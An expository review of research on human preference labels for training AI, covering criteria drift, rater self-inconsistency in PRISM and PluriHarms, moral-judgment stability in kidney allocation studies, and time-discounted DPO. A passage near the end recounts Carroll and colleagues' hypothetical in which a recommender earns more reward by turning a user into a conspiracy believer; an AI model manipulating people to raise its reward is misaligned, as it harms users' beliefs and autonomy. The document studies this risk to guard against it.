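People have to interpret written rules, and they may need to see examples before they know what rule they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked nine people who build products with language models to create automatic checks for a simple task. A model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded the outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used a tool that looked for checks matching their grades.

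Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those in which most items were. The same list of two proper nouns and one common noun would therefore have failed early in the session and passed later, under a criterion with the same name.

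Participants also understood the same words differently. One thought a rule against hashtags meant the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both a check for the "#" character, and its results matched only the second person's grades.

This was a small study of volunteers who had up to 40 minutes with the tool. They set their own criteria, so they resemble the researchers who write guidelines more than the paid raters who follow them. But Mu and colleagues had a similar experience when they told raters to collect "diverse" responses, then had to keep explaining what they meant and adding examples.

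Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria given more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. The study was too short to test this. If Shankar and colleagues are right, the covariate shift from a new model can itself lead to concept drift, since people who see new kinds of answers may change their minds about the old ones.

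OpenAI's own instructions support the objection that rules need examples. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including four to six short labeled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable content in each policy. It also suggests testing a revised policy before adopting it, to find unclear examples and overly broad definitions. Safety Reasoner depends more deeply on human judgments, because OpenAI first trained it by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions. If those experts tended to read rules strictly, the model may have learned to do the same, and editing a policy wouldn't necessarily change that.

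Written rules still reduce the work of keeping judgments up to date. After a revision, a developer can check six examples in a few minutes, but not tens of thousands of labels. They save less work when a quality is hard to put into rules. For essay writing, for example, Mu and colleagues would combine rules on specific points, such as avoiding slang, with human judgments of overall quality.

For those judgments, a developer might look for criteria drift by checking whether raters contradict their earlier answers. This check could miss drift when raters try to stay consistent. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to match earlier grades.

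## PRISM and PluriHarms: raters who contradict their own scores

Checking whether raters contradict themselves requires data in which one person judged the same thing more than once, and popular preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats in two datasets that link each score to a rater. In PRISM (2024), people chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that many stored scores don't reflect real preferences. Some of their examples are hard to explain any other way, but several of their percentages don't measure how often people contradict themselves.

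### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then paired prompts from the same rater if the lists had a cosine similarity (1 means identical) of at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

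Many of these pairs are not contradictions. In PRISM, the search matched prompts but not replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply. A rater who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a bad answer to the same question is rating them properly.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those seven, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a middle school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher gave the answer the researchers expected, but that pair of scores still counts toward the 35.7%. Percentages in the paper's appendix imply about 106 such cases, or 44% of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs. The other three pairs of prompts are a fairer test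 because each makes the same request in different words. On these, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

It's also unclear how many pairs in PRISM are inconsistent. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain why the main count is so much smaller. The average difference reported for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, doesn't fit them either. If four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 63 on average, but the 44 that the paper examines closely differ by an average of 35. Both the 23.7 figure and the claim that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs probably come from the larger set. PRISM's raters saw several models' replies to the same opening message, so the larger set probably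 consists mostly of different replies with different scores.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, replies and models. That left 44 cases. In one, a user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

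They sorted the 44 cases into four categories, two of which come from older research on how people answer questions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave barely correlated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. That makes the answer sensitive to wording, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can lead to different choices. The answer can also depend on the format, because people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did this in 12% of cases.

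| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (non-attitude) | 25 (57%) | The greeting above | Exclude or give less weight |
| Opinion built on the spot (constructed preference) | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Faulty measurement | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
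| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Keep |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that raters have no opinion behind 57% of their judgments. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, which a reader would need to calculate a self-agreement rate.

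The sorting also depends on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a routine greeting, so they put all 18 cases of generic small talk under "no real opinion". They then cite the strong link between content and category as evidence for the categories, though their definitions made that link likely. They acknowledge that having no opinion and having a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

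Some of the 44 cases may not come from separate occasions. One repeated reply refers back to advice about investing money, and another agrees to stop discussing slavery. A rater is unlikely to have had either conversation twice, word for word. After the opening message, PRISM shows two replies from the same model side by side, and these are probably identical in some cases. A rater might then score one copy higher just to pick one. That difference would result from a flaw in the interface, so it couldn't be used to measure how opinions hold up over time.

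The greeting is more likely to be a real repeat, since it came up three times. But the rater may still have been grading it against the other models' replies on the screen, much as MacGlashan's participants praised or punished the same step depending on the dog's earlier behavior. A developer loses little by dropping greetings from the data. It would be more worrying if people were as inconsistent about which requests are dangerous.

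### Do inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores. If so, inconsistency would bias the average toward permissiveness, and collecting more scores from the same mix of people would not correct it.

To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores:

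$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as their scores on unrelated prompts. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

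This ratio uses a rater's scores for different prompts within a theme, not repeated judgments of the same prompt. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt in the theme a 95.

Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, the variance of scores with an average of *m* can't exceed *m*(100 − *m*). That is 2,500 for an average of 50, but only 900 for an average of 90. Dividing by each rater's usual variance reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose two raters use only the scores 0 and 100:

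| | Privacy prompts scored 100 | All prompts scored 100 | Variances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90% | 50% | 900 / 2,500 | 0.36 |
| Lenient rater | 60% | 40% | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1.00 |

By this measure the lenient rater is as inconsistent as chance, although neither rater has ever given the same prompt two different scores. A pattern like this alone could produce the reported correlation. The three pairs of reworded prompts show a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. Scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points for 5% of raters on a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives (average score 6) and for 22% on a question about finding weaknesses in an app (average about 49).

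The most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure apparently adds two separate comparisons. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the label of 17 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts.

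Some flips would happen even if the filter selected raters at random, because the designers of PluriHarms looked for prompts that people disagree about. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, five raters drawn at random will reach the opposite majority 41% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random halves. The more consistent half also gave higher harm scores, so selecting them should turn some "harmless" labels into "harmful" ones regardless of why they were consistent. A developer who applied this filter might just be adopting a stricter standard. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether that would improve a reward model.

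### Labeling the same texts again

Deliberately asking raters the same question again avoids most of these problems, but few studies do it. Researchers have tried it with moral choices about kidney patients and with chatbot responses, where raters in one study repeated their earlier judgment 68% of the time. Language researchers usually report only agreement between raters. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues argue in *Consistency is Key* (2025) for also measuring how often raters agree with themselves. An earlier study of hate speech labels by Abercrombie and others, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement* (2023), found that this self-agreement declines over time. Hate speech labels are similar to the harm judgments that chatbot developers collect, so old safety labels might also come out differently if raters were asked again.

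A decline doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters learn from the work itself. They gave 25 people AI-generated conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and asked them to identify any of 20 techniques, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 conversations in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

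On average, people kept only 65% of their original technique labels. Self-agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while agreement between different raters was about 0.32. Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent (0.51) than the teenagers, parents and teachers (0.39).

The changes were systematic. The total number of labels hardly moved (1,821, then 1,816), but "liking" became 25% less common and "labeling", a technique with clearer signs in the text, became 46% more common. Ordinary wavering would tend to move labels both ways and leave the count for each technique roughly the same. The raters also became faster and more confident, and experts, unlike non-experts, began listing more possible consequences for the teenager (3.3 per conversation, up from 2.3).

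Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labeled examples and tested it on the other conversations. Its score was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones. But after the first week, the researchers had held a session to answer raters' questions. The later labels and the test labels both came after that session, so they may have matched better just because raters were working from the same clarifications. The experiment shows that practice or the session changed how people labeled, with weaker evidence that it made them more accurate. A developer who collects judgments over several weeks could mistake the effects of practice or clarification for a change in what people value.

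Even a person who wrote the categories can apply them differently later. The expert in Shvets's study of Sumerian myths designed the labeling scheme, yet her self-agreement on labels was only 0.17 to 0.29 across gaps of five weeks to ten months. Some of the disagreement was about where in the story a function began. In one myth, she placed the start of the same function one step apart in different readings 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. A score that counts only exact matches records these near misses as complete disagreements. One reader is very little evidence, but the problem could affect any task in which neighboring categories are hard to separate.

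### Meta's test of noisy labels

If people are this inconsistent, a developer might decide to trust only judgments on which several raters agree. Meta tested this for its social chatbots. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each of a set of response pairs from user conversations. They trained one reward model on only the unanimous pairs, another on every label including the conflicting ones, and a third on one randomly chosen label per pair. They then tested each model on new pairs, using either one random label or only unanimous pairs:

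| Training labels | Accuracy on single random labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The model trained about as well on single labels as on unanimous ones. Single labels were also much cheaper, since Meta needed three judgments to find out whether a pair was unanimous. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, gave similar results.

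As test data, single labels were far less useful. They showed almost no improvement from training, while the unanimous pairs showed a gain of about four points. A little algebra explains how noise can hide progress. Suppose a model picks the better response with probability *a*, and a test label is right with probability *q*, independently of the model. The measured accuracy is then

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

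so any real improvement in *a* shrinks by a factor of 2*q* − 1. If 70% of the labels are right, a gain of four points appears as 1.6. A developer would need about six times as many test pairs to detect it equally reliably, and even a perfect model would score only 70%.

Unanimous pairs are an easier test than real conversations because they leave out the close calls. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a real preference, since three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time. Nie and colleagues limit their conclusion to engagement, which is subjective, and think tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

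### When averaging removes error

Noisy labels can train a good model because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose 90% of raters would choose A over B if they never slipped, but each rater accidentally gives the opposite answer 20% of the time. The share choosing A falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

A still wins, but by a smaller margin. Learning the order of the two responses takes more labels, but the labels don't have to be perfect. The model can also combine evidence across pairs, so no single pair needs several judgments.

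The calculation changes if the mistakes favor a particular kind of response. Suppose careful raters would choose the longer of two responses 40% of the time, but a fifth of raters are in a hurry and always pick the longer one. The longer response then gets 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52% of the choices, so it wins even though careful raters would usually choose the shorter one. Another thousand labels from the same people would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

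PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. On the question about finding weaknesses in an app, many raters gave very different scores to the two wordings, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because increases and decreases canceled out. When a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems was reworded, the average across 91 people fell from 79.6 to 64.7, and one rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. Adding raters would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not remove it. The gap may reflect a real difference between the prompts rather than an error. A single researcher decided that they were equivalent, but one asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which some people may have found less sinister than a request to ignore alarms.

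Averaging works fairly well when people have no opinion. If they answer at random, their choices split evenly and the reward model learns to give the two responses similar scores. But a pair that divides people into two groups with strong opposing preferences produces the same even split. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object that preference datasets routinely collapse several people's labels into one, which creates an artificial consensus. This loses nothing for the greeting, but for a question about religion or politics, the average may describe an opinion that nobody holds.

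Developers need individual labels and repeated items to tell these cases apart. When a dataset has no repeats, they can look for circular preferences, as Amidei proposed, but that test is weak for forced choices. Someone who compares three responses in pairs and chooses at random each time will avoid a circle 75% of the time.

Planned repeats are inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If raters gave the same answer 80% of the time, those 500 repeats would estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater would give each rater's own rate a standard error of about nine points, which is enough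 to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank the careful raters.

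## Kidney allocation: the same moral question asked again over two weeks

Two studies of kidney transplants showed members of the public pairs of hypothetical patients, asked which one should get the only available kidney, and deliberately repeated some of the questions over the following days. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, put the number of people waiting for a kidney in the United States at roughly 100,000 and argue that AI could help doctors choose between them if it learned from people's moral judgments. Such projects usually ask each person only once. Kidney cases suit a study of repeated judgments because each patient is described by a short list of facts. Researchers can estimate how much weight a person gives to each fact, which is much harder when the person is comparing two chatbot answers.

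### Where people changed their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. They asked each person to complete ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks, and analyzed data from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. Six of the choices were repeated in every session. The researchers varied the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeated choices harder to recognize.

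When nearly everyone agreed on a choice, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial choices, this fell to between 86% and 90%. The paper's abstract reports that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial choices, but its tables show 10% to 14%. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to a repeated choice at least once.

These percentages are based on how often people departed from their usual answer, which is rarer than giving two answers that contradict each other. By the formula for repeated answers, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves on about 24% of repeats. The 86% is therefore not directly comparable with the 68% of judgments that chatbot raters repeated.

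Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the choices). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The best predictor of changes was how close the two patients' scores were, with people changing their answers more often when the scores were similar.

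A developer can't simply drop the choices on which people waver, because only close trade-offs show how many years of life people think a dependent is worth. If one patient would gain more years and also has more dependents, nearly everyone picks that patient, however they weigh the two.

Changing an answer on a close call may not be inconsistent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each day while following the same rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a website that let people flip a coin instead of choosing, which is a way to record indifference that a forced choice would hide.

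### Measuring answers and the rules behind them

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a larger study by many of the same researchers. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Patients differed in up to eight ways, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In one of the hardest scenarios, patient A had waited nine years, had no criminal record, had two children and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B had committed two serious crimes, but had four children and would gain 15 years of life.

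The study measures response stability for each person and scenario:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times they saw the scenario}}$$

Suppose a woman completes three sessions and so sees each repeated scenario six times. Her answers are invented, but the scenario types are real:

| Scenario | Chose A | Chose B | Response stability |
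|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Easy 2 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Medium 1 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Medium 2 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Hard 1 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Hard 2 | 2 | 4 | 67% |

Her average is 83%, so she departed from her usual answer 17% of the time. Among the real participants, the rate of departure ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the scenario.

The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered six repeats by flipping a coin would average 66%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Our participant's 67% on the hard scenarios is no better than chance. A change rate of 20% is also closer to random than it looks, because random answers would produce a rate of only 34% with six repeats and 38% with ten.

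Model stability uses all 60 choices in a session. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random choices. They corrected the share on which the models agreed for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If our participant's first two models agree on 80% of the choices and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If her first and third models agree on 75%, her model stability is 0.5. In the study, model stability was weakly negatively correlated with the time between sessions (−0.12).

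Two models can also disagree because 60 choices are too few to determine a person's rule. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating people who applied one fixed rule without error. In their second study, models from different sessions of the same simulated person agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people. If real rules are about as easy to learn as the simulated one, more than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

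Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than two models of the same person. That 73% is probably higher than it would have been with equal data, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each.

### Fewer factors, many factors and shifting weights

*Moral Change or Noise?* splits its participants at the median of each measure, which gives four groups:

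| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few factors, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more factors and narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many factors, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most factors, and gave them different weights from session to session |

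The narrowing is a real but modest trend across sessions. The shifting weights in the last group are harder to interpret. The study measures shifts by adding up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so the total can only rise. It rose most for people who gave inconsistent answers, but inconsistent answers would make the estimated weights vary even if those people's values stayed the same.

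A consistent person can also appear to change weights because the model is too simple. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney choices. One participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. Another cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A model that gives each factor one fixed weight can't represent either rule, so its estimates may depend on which random choices a session included.

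The grouping may also be flawed because each person's model stability is a sum of comparisons between consecutive sessions, and the paper mentions no adjustment for people who completed fewer sessions. The sum includes two comparisons for someone with three sessions and four for someone with five. Some people may have landed in an unstable group because they left early.

### How instability affects prediction

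The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices they had held out. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 points. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, and the gap shrank because it also predicted stable people badly.

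Some of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model can't predict when a person will depart from their usual answer. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the least stable group partly by how poorly people's choices in one session predicted their choices in the next.

A better test of change is whether predictions get worse with time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant in three of the four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, but it was small. If the logarithms in the paper's regression are natural ones, a model trained on the first session had an error of about 27% for this group at the 10th question after training and 31% at the 240th. For the most stable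 group, the error rose from 15% to 17%. Collecting newer answers might undo these increases, but most of the gap between the groups was there from the start, which fits wavering better than a gradual change in values.

### Change of mind, wavering or fatigue

Response stability can't show whether people changed their minds, because it doesn't depend on the order of their answers. Someone who answers AAAAAAABBB and someone who answers ABAABAAABA both score 70%. The first has probably changed their mind, and the second is probably wavering.

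The study's design could have helped here, because it repeated scenarios both within and between sessions, as the true-and-error model requires. But neither kidney study reports the within-session and between-session contradiction rates separately. Sociologists face the same problem with surveys. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) contrasts answers that vary around a fixed baseline with answers that change durably when people learn something new.

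A third round of questions can help tell these apart. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 14% of answers switched sides between the first two rounds. People who had switched were much more likely than others to switch again in the third round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

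The published figures support a more moderate conclusion, that wavering probably explains most of the switches but not all. If people waver between two answers with fixed probabilities, half of all switches should reverse the next time the question is asked, because the first answer is equally likely to have been the usual one or the unusual one. The neutral midpoint on the scale lowers this share a little. A lasting change of mind would not reverse. The published rates imply that roughly a third of the switches reversed within a week. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the scenarios accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two rounds.

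Even a lasting change can have different causes. Suppose someone considers life expectancy, dependents and waiting time in the first session, but only life expectancy by the fourth. She may have worked out that she cares only about life expectancy, or she may have become tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Both explanations predict the same choices and faster answers. A retest after a long rest would help distinguish them, but someone bored with the task could still be bored a month later.

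Participants' self-reports weakly suggest that some of them took shortcuts. After the fifth session, they rated how much each factor had influenced them. The two groups with stable answers relied on few factors but reported that more of them mattered, so their ratings matched their choices less closely than the other groups' did. If they had decided that the other factors were irrelevant, they should have rated them that way. However, the difference was barely significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the factors or described their strategy. Still, a developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may be selecting people who found an easy rule.

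In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 people changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then realized that those hours might indicate quality of life. A developer who saw only the choices might have attributed the change to noise. But asking for reasons can itself prompt people to reconsider, so it isn't a neutral way to find out what they thought before.

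All this evidence comes from laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and doctors or patients might answer differently. Both kidney studies also excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so less attentive raters may change their answers more often. The studies lasted days, while developers reuse judgments for years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports that short survey studies suggest attitudes and values rarely change permanently after a person's early years, but longer ones find changes after major life transitions.

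### Which answer an AI should follow

If someone's answers differ, an AI could follow the first, the latest, an average, or the one they would give after reflection.

An advantage of the first answer is that later events can't have influenced it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people a random assessment of their moral views, supposedly from an AI, before they made 20 kidney decisions. Those told they would care more about life expectancy went on to favor patients with a higher life expectancy. An AI that gave such assessments and then learned from the decisions that followed would be learning its own suggestions.

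The danger grows when a system can earn more reward by changing people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. If the system gets −100 for the first one it shows him and +100 for each later one, it earns the most in the long run by turning him into a believer. Scoring everything by Bob's first preference removes this incentive, but it can also trap people in views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that learns from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought could keep encouraging those patterns.

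Following the latest answer lets people change their minds and makes use of any practice or new information they have had. A developer can also give recent answers more weight without discarding the old ones. But people may have been most tired when they gave their latest kidney answers, and a chatbot may have influenced its users' latest answers the most. Sometimes there are good reasons to follow either answer. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the situation she was trying to guard against.

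Averaging a person's answers makes sense if they waver, but not if they have changed their mind. If someone used to count each dependent as worth two years of life and now thinks dependents shouldn't matter, the average counts each dependent as worth one year, a rule they have never held.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing among a person's changing preferences and found that each could either encourage harmful influence or make a system too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal lets a system act only in ways that the person would prefer to inaction under every preference they might come to have. A developer could apply a similar test to stored judgments by keeping only those that a person gives every time. For kidneys, this would remove many of the close trade-offs that show how people weigh one factor against another, though a surgeon with one kidney and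 two patients must still choose without a unanimous answer.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg favor the answer people would give if they were informed, rational and impartial. A surgeon told them he was once woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. His answer that night was his most recent, but he would have good reason to prefer one he had given when rested.

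To estimate such an answer, they suggest varying how much information people get and how many factors they have to compare, then measuring how their judgments change. This could show, for example, that someone gives a factor more weight only when there are too many others to keep track of. The experiment can't settle whether that change is confusion or a reasonable response to a different situation, so somebody has to decide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave as much of this as possible to the people whose judgments the AI is learning, by correcting only for influences those people reject, such as favoritism. They also wouldn't let the AI choose the patient. If its prediction differed from the surgeon's choice at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague before deciding.

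## Discounting old judgments: a training method for preferences that drift

A developer who decides to follow people's latest answers still has to decide how to use the earlier ones, which usually make up most of the archive. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose keeping every judgment but giving it less weight as it ages. They call the method non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), using the statistical term for a quantity whose behavior changes over time.

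### A weight that shrinks with age

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each response one permanent score. Son and colleagues use a dynamic version, which statisticians have also applied to sports tournaments, where the scores depend on the time *t* of the judgment:

$$P(A \succ B \text{ at time } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A(t) - s_B(t))}}$$

The developer wants the scores at the present time *T*, but every stored judgment reflects the scores at some earlier time. Estimating separate scores for each date would take far more data. NS-DPO therefore fits only the current scores and lets old pairs influence them less. It multiplies the usual DPO loss for each pair by a power of a discount γ between 0 and 1:

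$$-\gamma^{\,T-t-1} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Pairs from the latest step have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, pairs from one step earlier have a weight of 0.95, and pairs from two steps earlier have a weight of 0.9025. The weight halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 steps, which is about three months if a step is a week and more than a year if it is a month. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

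Ordinary DPO gives outdated pairs a lot of weight in training, because a policy that has learned the new preferences disagrees with the old labels. NS-DPO gives pairs less weight the older they are. It needs a date for every pair, which many public datasets don't provide.

The older alternative is a sliding window, which gives full weight to the latest *w* steps and drops everything before them. A window suits a developer who knows when preferences changed. Suppose raters chose A over B 80% of the time until 20 steps ago and have chosen it 20% of the time since, and the archive covers 100 steps with the same number of judgments at each. Weighting all the judgments equally gives A 68% of the choices, so the wrong response wins. A discount of 0.95 per step gives A 41%, which correctly ranks B first but greatly understates the current preference for it. A 20-step window gives the correct 20%.

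### What the discount costs

When nothing has changed, old judgments are as good as new ones and discounting them only makes the estimates noisier. The effective sample size, the same measure used for importance weights, shows by how much. This table again assumes 100 steps with equal numbers of judgments:

| Discount γ | Steps until the weight halves | Effective number of steps | Share of total weight on the latest 20 steps |
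|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | never | 100 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 92 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 19 | 88% |
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 6 | 99.9% |

With γ = 0.95, 10,000 judgments give estimates about as noisy as 3,850 equally weighted ones would, so the random errors are about 60% larger than if all 10,000 were weighted equally. This loss of precision grows with the archive. However far back the data goes, the effective number of steps can't exceed (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 39 for γ = 0.95, so having ten times as many old judgments would barely improve the estimates.

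Son and colleagues prove a guarantee that reflects this trade-off. They measure drift by a "variation budget" *B*, the total distance that the parameters of the best policy move over the whole period. They then set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. More drift calls for a steeper discount, and as *B* approaches zero the method turns into ordinary DPO. With this choice, the trained policy's expected reward under current preferences falls short of the best policy's by at most about

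$$d \, B^{1/2} \, n^{-1/4}$$

for *n* stored pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many pairs. Comparable bounds for preferences that never change shrink with the square root of *n*, so halving them takes only four times as many.

The guarantee covers only a simplified kind of policy (one whose scores are linear in fixed features), requires judgments from every time step, and assumes that the developer knows *B*. Preferences can jump at any moment but can't keep drifting forever. If they moved at a steady rate, *B* would grow in proportion to the amount of data, and collecting more data would no longer shrink the bound.

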